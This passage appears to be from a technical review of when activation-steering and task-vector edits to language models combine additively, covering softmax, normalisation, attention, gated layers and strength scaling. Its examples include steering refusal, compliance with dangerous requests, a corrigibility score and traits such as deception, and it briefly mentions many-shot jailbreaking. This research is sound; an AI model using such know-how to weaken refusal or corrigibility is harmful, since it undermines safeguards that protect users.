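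Nor can an engineer find the interaction by scaling each edit separately. To second order, F(2a) − 2F(a) = aᵀHa, which contains no information about b. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a network multiplies two activations that both equal x. Adding δ₁ to one and δ₂ to the other gives

(x + δ₁)(x + δ₂) = x² + xδ₁ + xδ₂ + δ₁δ₂.

Applied alone, each edit has an effect exactly proportional to its strength, so it passes every scaling test. The interaction term, δ₁δ₂, appears only when both edits are applied.

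The interaction between two edits is hard to measure when the edits are tiny, even though the mathematics is cleanest there, because the interaction shrinks with the square of the edits' size and measurement noise does not. Erramilli derives a similar trade-off for estimating an effect per unit of edit. Curvature makes the estimate worse as the edit grows, while dividing by a very small edit magnifies any error in the score. A developer who plans to use two edits at particular strengths should measure the interaction at those strengths.

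### The effect of the measurement scale

The same two edits can add on one measure and interact on another. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and z is the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. The softmax then gives the first answer a probability of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Let each of two edits raise z by 2, and let both together raise it by exactly 4. The effects on z add perfectly, but the effects on the probability do not:

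| Starting z | Unedited probability | With one edit | With both edits | Rise from one edit | Rise from both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.18 |

The probability curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. When the model starts at −4, the first edit moves it onto a steeper part of the curve, so the second has a larger effect. If it starts at 1, the second edit has a smaller effect because the first has already raised the probability most of the way to 100%. If the first answer means complying with a dangerous request, adding the separate effects in the first row gives a predicted compliance rate of 22% for the combined model, but the actual rate is 50%.

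The interaction is proportionally smaller for smaller edits, as the Hessian formula predicts. In the first row, where each edit raises z by 2, the interaction is 138% of the sum of the two separate effects. If each edit raised z by 0.2, it would be about 11%.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified language model in which steering shifts the logits exactly linearly, so any failure of additivity in the probabilities must come from the softmax. In real models, the layers after the edit also contribute. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) calculates a Hessian for steering vectors, using a target token's negative log-probability as the score, and splits the Hessian into two parts. One comes from the softmax and the logarithm, and would remain even if the logits responded linearly to steering. The other comes from the curvature of the later layers.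 The first part is usually larger, so an interaction measured this way may be weak evidence about whether the network itself combines the edits linearly.

Logit differences avoid the curvature of the softmax. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly a vector steers by taking the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the opposite answer. This is a sensible choice for studying the network, but it can hide a failure that users would see. Suppose a model always picks the higher-scoring answer and prefers a safe answer by 1.5 logits. Two edits each lower this margin by 1 logit, and together they lower it by 2, so their effects on the logits add exactly. A test that recorded only the chosen answer would show no change from either edit alone and a reversal from the two together.

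A judge's score on a scale from 0 to 100 has a floor and a ceiling, which is why the sycophancy reductions that Perin and colleagues measured could not have added. A change from 10 to 20 may also reflect a larger or smaller change in behavior than one from 70 to 80.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for the name task, the other 118 heads, or both. Removing the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had been removed. No such change of scale can make the effects of the two removals add, because the direction of one effect depends on whether the circuit is present.

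Researchers can also look for interactions in the model's activations, before the output. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B date problems that required working out the gap between two months and applying it to a third. They split each activation exactly into an overall mean, a separate contribution from each month, and interaction terms. Removing the interaction between the first two months from a middle layer sharply reduced accuracy. The model needed this interaction to calculate the gap, so a lack of additivity is not in itself a fault.

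Arora and colleagues define each contribution as an average over all settings of the other months, not as a change from an unedited model. If two edits, a and b, can each be on or off, the average effect of a, with b on in half the cases, is F(a) + ½I(a, b). The average effect of b is F(b) + ½I(a, b). These averages always sum to F(a + b), however strongly the edits interact, so detecting the interaction requires a comparison with the effects of each edit alone.

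### Orthogonality and joint success

Engineers sometimes choose orthogonal steering vectors, for which aᵀb = 0, in the hope that they won't interfere. For small edits, additivity requires aᵀHb = 0, which is a different condition because H depends on the model and the measure. The two conditions agree for every pair of vectors only if H is a non-zero multiple of the identity matrix, which means the curvature is the same in all directions. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, Azizi and colleagues estimated that the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

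In the multiplication example, adding δ₁ to one activation and δ₂ to another uses orthogonal vectors, yet their effects interact. If the score is linear, effects add even when the two vectors point the same way.

Experiments on refusal also show that orthogonality is too weak a test. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that intervening on either of two orthogonal refusal directions changed how strongly the model represented the other. The paper therefore proposes a stricter condition, representational independence, under which an intervention on one direction leaves the representation of the other unchanged throughout the network. Even this doesn't guarantee that the edits' effects on the output add, because a model could represent two features independently and then multiply them.

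Two edits can meet a developer's target even if their effects don't add. Suppose the developer wants the first answer in the table to have a probability of at least 0.9. Starting from z = 1, the two edits together raise it to 0.99, despite an interaction of −0.18. Edits whose effects add exactly can also miss a target, because the effects can partly cancel, as those of the vectors for a concise and an expert tone may do.

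### Keeping each edit at the same strength

A test for interference between edits must give each one the same strength in the combination as it had alone. Summing the vectors does this, but averaging n vectors divides every strength by n, so the average can have a weaker effect even if the edits don't interfere.

Suppose three steering vectors each produce a behaviour at length 20 but not at length 7. Averaging them scales each one down to a length of about 6.7, so all three behaviours could disappear even if the vectors don't interact.

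Rescaling the average to the length of a single vector doesn't fully solve the problem. The average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length is 1/√n times as long as each of them. Multiplying it by √n restores the overall length but leaves each vector at 1/√n of the strength it has when used alone, or about 35% with eight vectors.

Task vectors, too, should be tested alone at the same strength they have in the combination. Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point gives θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂, which applies each task vector at half strength. A developer may do this because, for example, the full sum damages the model's general abilities. The averaged model should then be compared with θ₀ + ½τ₁ and θ₀ + ½τ₂, tested separately.

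### Comparing predicted and observed effects

Researchers can plot the observed joint effect against the sum of the separate effects for many prompts or pairs of edits. If the effects add, the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. If the points lie close to a line through the origin with a slope of 0.5, the joint effect is predictable but only half as large as additivity implies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* therefore uses both the slope and R², the share of the variation in joint effects that the sums explain.

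Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, give a useful example of the method, although they tested cues in prompts rather than steering or task vectors. They wrote conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, then asked the model to recommend five films. Conversations with two kinds of hint had two of each. In the matching single-cue conversations, neutral remarks replaced both hints of one kind, so each cue was as strong alone as in combination.

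The shift is how far the recommendations moved from those in a neutral conversation, measured by comparing the meanings of the films' plot summaries. In three models, the regression of observed on predicted shifts had a slope of 0.39 to 0.49, and the joint shift was on average 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts.

This result needs some caution. Almost any change to a conversation can swap a film or two, so a distance includes some movement unrelated to the cues. Adding two distances counts that movement twice. Random error in the single-cue measurements also flattens a regression line, even when the true effects add.

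Yan and colleagues found almost no interaction when they calculated the four-condition interaction term for a different measure, the share of recommended films associated with a particular group. For the first cue in each pair, the average interaction was −0.0007, and none of 90 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The result for activations was different again. If the changes added exactly, the change caused by race and gender cues together would equal the sum of the separate changes. In Llama 3 8B, the best reconstruction of the combined change used about 0.84 of the race change and 0.80 of the gender change, and it was still incomplete.

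A stricter form of regression tests predictions on combinations left out of the fit. Erramilli fitted one formula with only separate effects and another that also included products of pairs, then compared their predictions on new combinations. For the name task in GPT-2 small, separate effects explained 75% of the variation, and adding a single product term raised this to 89%. For a set of steering directions in Qwen2.5 7B, separate effects explained 98% of the variation in a refusal score, and adding all 28 pair products did not detectably improve the predictions.

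## Which parts of a transformer break additivity

Suppose an engineer adds two steering vectors, a and b, to the residual stream h at the same layer. The stream becomes h + a + b, which contains exactly the sum of the two edits. Any interaction has to arise afterwards, as the model processes the edited stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a typical transformer block in two steps:

u = h + Attention(Norm(h))

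h′ = u + MLP(Norm(u))

Norm is a normalisation step that rescales the vector. After the last block, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.

The blocks only add to the stream, so a and b themselves reach the last layer unchanged. If R(v) is the total change that a vector v causes in the blocks' outputs, the interaction in the final stream is

R(a + b) − R(a) − R(b).

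*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the blocks' outputs become much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. A vector added in the second half may therefore have less opportunity to interact with another, although even a small output can change a lot in response to an edit.

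### Normalisation

LayerNorm, the usual normalization method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and offset to each entry. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. Every step except the division is affine. The divisor depends on the vector, so an edit that changes the divisor also rescales everything else in the stream, including any other edit.

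A simplified version, which divides a vector by its length, shows the effect. Let h = (3, 4), a = (5, 0) and b = (0, 5).

| Edit | Edited vector | Length | Normalised vector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5.00 | (0.60, 0.80) | – |
| a | (8, 4) | 8.94 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.29, −0.35) |
| b | (3, 9) | 9.49 | (0.32, 0.95) | (−0.28, 0.15) |
| a and b | (8, 9) | 12.04 | (0.66, 0.75) | (0.06, −0.05) |

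The separate changes sum to about (0.01, −0.20), but the joint change is about (0.06, −0.05). The sum overestimates the fall in the second entry by a factor of four, even though a and b are orthogonal. The vector a contributes 5/8.94 to the first entry of the normalised vector when it is added alone, but only 5/12.04 when b is added too.

Small edits come much closer to adding because RMSNorm applies approximately the same linear map to all of them. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives this map, the derivative of RMSNorm. It removes the part of a small change that points along the current vector and divides the rest by a number proportional to that vector's length. In the example, making a and b a tenth as long reduces the gap between the joint change and the sum of the separate changes from 0.16 to 0.005.

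An edit is small here if it is short compared with the stream. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) derives the exact error from treating normalisation to unit length as linear when a smaller orthogonal vector is added to a large one. If the smaller vector is ρ times as long as the larger one, the error is √(1 + ρ²) − 1, which is 0.005 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.41 when the two are equally long. The paper's result concerns the output of particular attention heads, but the formula holds for any two orthogonal vectors.

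An edit that has no effect alone can still weaken another. If a is (3, 4), the same as h, it doubles the stream's length but leaves the normalised vector at (0.60, 0.80). Adding b then moves the normalised vector by 0.21 instead of 0.32.

The stream is an exact sum, but *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the final normalisation prevents the logits from splitting into separate contributions. To measure how much this matters, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, took each attention head in GPT-2 Small, subtracted its output from the final stream and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this change with an estimate that kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value. The average error was 49% of the average effect.

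They then replaced the divisors throughout the model with constants, one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning as they went. The error fell to zero, which is guaranteed when the last step is affine. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but ordinary normalisation had an error of 58%. Removing normalisation from four sizes of GPT-2 raised their prediction loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered collection of text.

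The same experiment included an edit that acts through the divisor. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons", which have large weights but shift all the logits about equally. An equal shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so these neurons affect predictions mainly by changing the final divisor. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of them at their average activations, loss rose in the original model but not in the model without normalisation. The effect was also weaker in the control, so fine-tuning accounts for part of the difference.

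Removing normalisation didn't make the rest of the network linear. Baroni and colleagues also used gradients to predict the effect of replacing activations in the residual stream with activations from another prompt. Such predictions would be exact in a linear model. The predictions were no more accurate without normalisation, which suggests that most of the error came from attention and the feedforward layers.

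### Attention

An attention head multiplies each token's normalised vector by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Its output for the current token t is Σⱼ Aₜⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the values of t and the earlier tokens. The weights Aₜⱼ sum to 1 and come from a softmax over the scores qₜ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a query.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, worked out what happens when an engineer adds a fixed vector s inside a head:

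- **Values.** Adding s to every token's value adds exactly s to the output, because the weights sum to 1.
- **Keys.** Adding s to every token's key has no effect. It raises all of the current token's scores by the same amount, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores.
- **Queries.** Adding s to the query multiplies the ratio of the weights on tokens i and j by exp(s · (kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d).

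Two query edits each multiply this ratio by such a factor, so their effects on the logarithm of the ratio add, but their effects on the attention weights do not. Similarly, edits whose effects on a logit difference add can still interact in their effect on the answer probability.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) states that query steering matters only if it shifts scores by different amounts for different tokens. It also finds that stronger steering diverts attention from important tokens more often.

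The head then multiplies the weights by the values, which is a second source of interaction. If edits change the weights by ΔA and the values by ΔV, the output becomes

(A + ΔA)(V + ΔV) = AV + ΔA V + A ΔV + ΔA ΔV.

Suppose an attention head puts half its weight on each of two tokens, both with a value of 0. Edit a moves the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and edit b raises the first token's value to 1. Edit a alone has no effect, because any average of two zeros is zero. Edit b alone raises the output by 0.5. Together, the edits raise it by 0.9.

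The last term vanishes if the values of all tokens shift by the same amount, because the changes in the attention weights sum to zero. Ordinary steering only approximates this uniform shift, because normalisation divides the steering vector by a different number at each token. Some methods, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, also leave the user's prompt unsteered. How much of the vector passes through a head then depends on the attention weight the head gives to steered tokens, and another edit can change that weight.

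For refusal, at least, steering seems to depend little on the attention weights. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters while blocking one route at a time. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced steering performance by an average of 8.83%. Freezing the values reduced it by 64.00%, and removing the vector's direct effect on the feedforward layers reduced it by 45.17%. These experiments tested single edits, so they don't show whether two edits add. But they suggest that the softmax inside attention is a minor source of interaction between refusal vectors, unless the vectors shift attention much more together than alone.

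Other edits work largely through the attention weights. Torop and colleagues raised a corrigibility score in Llama 3.1 8B from 1.94 to 3.29, on a scale of 1 to 4, by steering only the queries. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) shows that attention is approximately linear near any fixed input, so even these effects should roughly add when the changes are small enough. The approximation doesn't hold far from that input, and stacking layers compounds the non-linearity.

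### Feedforward layers

A feedforward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the non-linear function, a single matrix could replace the two. The simplest such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for each entry z.

If a unit has z = −3 and two edits each raise z by 2, either edit alone brings z to −1 and leaves the output at 0. Together they bring z to 1 and the output to 1. Testing each edit separately would show no effect at any strength up to the one used, even though the combination switches the unit on.

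Two edits can also have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. If z starts at 1 and each edit lowers it by 1, either edit alone reduces the output from 1 to 0. Both together also reduce it to 0, which is half the predicted fall. The effects add exactly when z stays on the same side of zero under each edit and under both together. For example, if z starts at 1 and each edit raises it by 2, the output rises to 3 with either edit and to 5 with both. Many models use GELU, which behaves similarly to ReLU but curves gradually around zero.

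Llama and Qwen models use gated layers instead. As *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, these layers multiply two projections of the input together. In the common SwiGLU version, one projection first passes through a smooth curve called swish. Even without the curve, the multiplication prevents additivity. If a unit outputs (p · x)(r · x) for fixed vectors p and r, adding a and b to x produces an interaction of

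(p · a)(r · b) + (p · b)(r · a).

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) traced each attention head's contribution through the feedforward layer. They recorded the normalisation coefficients and gate values during an ordinary run, then held them fixed while passing each contribution through separately. With those values fixed, the layer is linear, so the contributions add. An actual edit changes the values, and how much it changes them determines how far the effects depart from additivity.

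In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested how much models use the non-linearity in practice. He replaced each feedforward layer, one at a time, with the linear map that best fit it. In GPT-2 Medium, this raised perplexity by 1.6% to 12.3%, excluding the first layer. In Pythia-2.8B, a model from a different family, the increase ranged from 1.9% to 513%, with the largest at the first layer.

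Most individual computations were close to linear, but a small minority were not. Balogh could not identify the exceptions from the token alone, because a list of tokens that needed the full layer in one set of texts had almost no predictive value in another. Two edits might therefore add well on average but interact strongly in a few contexts that are hard to predict. Balogh also used ordinary text and unedited activations, but a steering vector can push activations into a range where the fitted linear map is less accurate.

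### Sampled tokens

The operations described so far all occur in a single pass over a fixed text. When a model writes an answer, an edit either changes the next token or leaves it the same, and once a token changes, the edited and unedited models continue from different texts.

Averaging over many sampled answers smooths out this jump but does not make the effects add. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 20% of the time, and follows through on half of those refusals. Edit a raises the first figure to 60%, and edit b raises the second to 90%. The rate of completed refusals is:

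- unedited: 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%
- with a: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%
- with b: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%
- with both: 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%

Adding the separate effects predicts 38%. The extra 16 points arise because b acts only on answers that begin with a refusal, and a makes such answers more common.

Much of an edit's effect can come from a single token. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector for the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the unsteered model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. They did not combine this vector with others, but a second edit that favoured a different opening could plausibly cancel most of its benefit.

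Researchers can exclude this feedback by scoring only the next token, as in a multiple-choice test, or by measuring logits on text chosen in advance. When the model generates text freely, the feedback matters least where one token is much more probable than the rest and neither edit, alone or combined with the other, comes close to changing which token is chosen.

### Changes to the weights

Task vectors change the matrices themselves. Suppose edits A and B both change the same matrix W. For a fixed input x,

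(W + A + B)x = Wx + Ax + Bx,

so their effects on the matrix's output add exactly. But suppose A changes one matrix, W₁, and B changes the next, W₂. The output is now

(W₂ + B)(W₁ + A)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Ax + BW₁x + BAx.

The terms W₂Ax and BW₁x are the separate effects of A and B. The cross-term, BAx, appears only when both edits are present.

The smallest example is y = w₂w₁x, with x = 1 and both weights equal to 1. Raising either weight by 0.5 increases y from 1 to 1.5. Raising both gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, but additive effects would give 2.0. The interaction of 0.25 is the product of the two weight changes.

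This network contains no activation function, softmax or normalisation, and doubling x doubles y. It is linear in its input but not in its weights, because it multiplies them together. Steering the same network causes no such problem. Adding s to the hidden value w₁x changes y by w₂s, no matter what other vectors the engineer adds. In a linear network with L layers, adding a vector a after layer ℓ changes the output by

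W_L … W_(ℓ+1) a.

This expression contains neither the input nor any other steering vector. So in a deep linear network, the effects of steering vectors add exactly, even when they are applied at different layers, but the effects of task vectors in general do not.

Combining the two kinds of edit can also produce a cross-term. If an engineer adds s to the hidden value and raises w₂ by 0.5, the increase in w₂ multiplies s, so y gains an extra 0.5s. Raising w₁ instead doesn't interact with s, because w₁ acts before the point where the engineer adds s.

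Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, so even a single task vector produces cross-terms between its own weight changes. If a task vector raises both weights in the example by 0.5, y increases by 1.25. At double strength, both weights are 2 and y is 4, an increase of 3 instead of the 2.5 that homogeneity requires.

Cross-terms also arise within a single attention head. The scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so a change to one interacts with a change to the other even before the softmax. The same applies to the value and output matrices.

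When weight changes are small, the cross-term between any two matrices is also small, but deeper networks have more pairs of layers and so more cross-terms. If an input of 1 is multiplied by ten weights of 1 in turn, raising any one weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output. Additivity therefore predicts an output of 2.0 when all ten increase by 0.1, but the actual output is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59.

### Edits at different depths

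The cross-term BAx arises because A changes B's input. When B is tested alone, its input is W₁x, but in the combined model it is (W₁ + A)x. Developers who test a late-layer weight edit by itself therefore measure its effect on inputs that the layer will not receive once they add an earlier edit.

A steering vector at a late layer is the same whatever the input, but the blocks after it may respond differently if an earlier edit has changed the stream. The change an early vector makes to the stream also varies from token to token. Sinii and colleagues compared the shift at each token with the average shift. If the layers between the vector and the measurement were affine, a vector added at every token would produce the same shift everywhere, with a cosine similarity of 1. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the vector. It then gradually declined, but never below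 0.3, and rose again in the later layers.

Normalisation between two layers can also weaken an edit. In the same model, vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 improved accuracy less than those for neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced this to the normalisation at the input of layer 25.

*Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that individual blocks respond almost linearly to weight edits when their inputs are held fixed, although whole models do not. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (Buzzega, Salami and colleagues, 2025) measured how far those inputs move when several fine-tuned models are merged into one. It tested image models trained on eight datasets, using a merging method that chooses each layer's new weights to match the old layers' outputs on their old inputs. The distribution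 of inputs changed at every layer after the merge, and the gap grew sharply with depth, especially in the larger model.

Summing task vectors is simpler than this method but changes later layers' inputs in the same way. Buzzega and colleagues reduced the mismatch by merging one layer at a time and recomputing the activations before choosing the next layer's weights. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) still treats the layers independently, but proves that the resulting loss of performance is at most a sum of layer-by-layer errors. Keeping the error small enough at every layer therefore limits the damage from cross-layer effects.

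## Does doubling a steering vector double its effect?

Doubling a steering vector roughly doubles its effect on some measures, such as the difference between two logits, if the vector is not too long. On other measures, doubling the vector can triple, quadruple or even reduce the effect. If an effect is homogeneous, meaning that it scales in proportion to the vector, its plot against the steering strength α is a straight line through the origin. A bend in the plot rules out both homogeneity and additivity.

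### A model with exactly linear logits

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau worked out these curves for a language model simple enough to solve exactly. Each token in the model's vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept. The model has a vector h for every context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits, with no layers in between. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in its training data. Their steering vector v is the average h of contexts that express a target concept minus the average h of contexts that do not.

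Steering changes the logits from Wh to

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv,

so every logit changes in exact proportion to α. Apart from a constant that the softmax ignores, the change in token z's logit per unit of strength is

M(z) = mean log p(z) in contexts with the concept − mean log p(z) in contexts without it.

The steered probability of z is then

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

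Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, and a vector for joy has M = 2 for "delighted", M = 1 for "pleased" and M = 0 for "table". The first two tokens make up the concept.

| Strength α | "delighted" | "pleased" | "table" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 17% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 42% | 23% | 35% | 65% |
| 3 | 76% | 15% | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 99% |

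"Pleased" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though its logit rises steadily. The slope of a token's probability is

p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M),

where the average is over the model's current distribution. Steering shifts that distribution towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising. A token gains probability while its own M is above the average and loses it afterwards. In this example the average passes 1, the value for "pleased", at a strength of about 1.9. Only the tokens with the highest M in the whole vocabulary gain at every strength, and only those with the lowest M lose at every strength. All others have a single peak, and tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it.

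The concept's total probability, P, follows an S-shaped curve. The slope of its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), equals the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. This gap is always positive, because M is above zero for every token in the target concept and at or below zero for every other token. If the gap were constant, the log-odds would be a straight line and P would be an exact logistic curve. In the table, the log-odds rises by 1.30, 1.53, 1.75 and 1.89 over the four steps, so it is nearly straight but not exactly.

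The probability itself is much further from proportional. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 almost triples the gain in joy, from 19 points to 55. Doubling it again increases the gain only to 89 points.

Side effects can be even harder to extrapolate. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability approaches zero as the steering strength becomes very positive or very negative, but it may rise first. A developer may therefore find that steering makes an unrelated concept more common at one strength and less common at another.

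### The cost in prediction error

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next, so a higher value means worse predictions. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering raises it by approximately

½α² × (the variance of M, averaged over contexts).

The variance is over the unsteered model's next-token probabilities. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. Doubling a weak vector therefore quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, however weak the vector is.

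Real models are not perfectly trained, so a small linear term may remain. For example, a vector for medical language could slightly improve a model's predictions on medical text.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat one vector at a time, but their proof extends easily to two. The following extension is not in their paper. Let vectors a and b, at the strengths used, change the logit of token z by A(z) and B(z). In the simplified model, both vectors together change it by exactly A(z) + B(z). For each context, the increase in cross-entropy is

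log E[exp(A + B)] − E[A + B],

where E is the average over the unsteered next-token probabilities. To second order this equals half the variance of A + B. Expanding the variance gives

cost of both ≈ ½Var(A) + ½Var(B) + Cov(A, B),

with each term averaged over contexts. The first two terms are the separate costs, and the covariance is the interaction term. It is positive when the two vectors tend to promote the same tokens and negative when they tend to work against each other.

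Suppose each vector alone raises cross-entropy by 0.02, and A and B have equal variances in every context. If A and B are uncorrelated, the joint increase is 0.04, as additivity predicts. It is 0.06 if their correlation is 0.5, 0.08 if they are identical, and zero if they are exact opposites. So the damage from two steering vectors doesn't necessarily add, even when their effects on every logit do. Choosing perpendicular vectors doesn't guarantee zero covariance, just as it doesn't rule out other interactions.

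### Very large strengths

In a real transformer, the logits cannot keep growing in proportion to α. If an engineer adds αv to the residual stream h, the stream after the last layer is

h + αv + R(α),

where R(α) is the sum of the later blocks' outputs. Each block normalises its input, so R(α) stays bounded while αv grows without limit. The final normalisation then removes the overall length, and the logits approach

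W · Norm(v).

This expression contains neither h nor the prompt, so a very strongly steered model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user wrote, and making the vector longer changes almost nothing. Cross-entropy levels off for the same reason.

A simple calculation shows how proportional growth slows as it approaches this limit. It assumes that v is perpendicular to the rest of the final stream and ignores any change in the blocks' outputs. If the added vector is r times as long as the rest of the stream, its share of the normalised stream is r/√(1 + r²). Doubling r from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies this share by 1.97, doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplies the share by 1.26, and doubling it from 10 to 20 increases the share by less than 1%.

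### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to check each completion for the concept.

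Most tokens related to the concept rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy and "murderous" and "deadly" for evil. For lying, they included both "thieves" and "truth". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a strength of zero in every model and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted.

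The S-curve prediction was less dependable, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as more often true than false. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and the curves were less clean for lying than for joy. Sometimes punctuation became the most likely token, and the output degenerated.

One apparent departure from the theory was partly a measurement error. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge wrongly counted texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge clearer instructions, with examples of what not to count, greatly reduced the early rise.

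They also usually told the judge to count any related word, even if the sentence made no sense. This leniency may explain why a stricter measure produced a different curve. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored how well each answer showed the trait. The scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, so doubling the vector past the peak lowers the trait score. Coherence and relevance dropped steadily towards zero as strength increased.

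The steering strength at which the peak occurred depended on the behaviour and on how well the vector was estimated. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception declined at lower strengths than formatting styles, some of which benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples still worked at higher strengths.

### Log-odds at moderate strengths

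The simplified model suggests looking for proportionality in logits or log-odds, and several experiments on real models support this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. They fitted a formula in which steering shifts the log-odds of the matching answer in proportion to its strength, and examples in the prompt shift it further. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five traits.

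Behaviour can change abruptly even when log-odds change linearly with steering strength. On the steep part of the S-curve, a slightly stronger vector can change the model's usual answer from no to yes. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering changes how many examples the prompt must contain before this switch occurs. Attackers exploit this kind of switch in many-shot jailbreaking, where they fill a prompt with examples of the model misbehaving.

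In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested higher steering strengths in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared the probabilities of two complete answers, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. The log-odds between the answers rose approximately linearly at first, then bent and finally flattened. One would expect the flattening from the large-strength limit. To measure whether the model was still doing the task, they also calculated the log-odds that it would give either answer. These were highest near zero strength and fell as strength increased in either direction. The researchers found similar curves when they scaled changes to the weights of a single layer.

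A steering vector's effect is sometimes proportional to its length over a wide range. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. Their vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference in activations between a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples. They shrank the vectors to the length of that difference and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. The numbers below give this change as a fraction of the gain from copying in activations from the prompt with correct examples at the steered layer and every later one.

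| Model | Effect at full length | Proportional prediction at natural size | Measured effect at natural size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.544 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Llama | 0.824 | 0.032 | 0.017 |

Qwen's response was close to proportional, while Llama's was about half the proportional value. Two points can't show whether the curve is straight between them, and each model was tested on only one task. But Shih and colleagues found that steering had almost no effect within the range of natural activation changes, so an engineer may have to go beyond that range.

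### Inputs that respond weakly or in reverse

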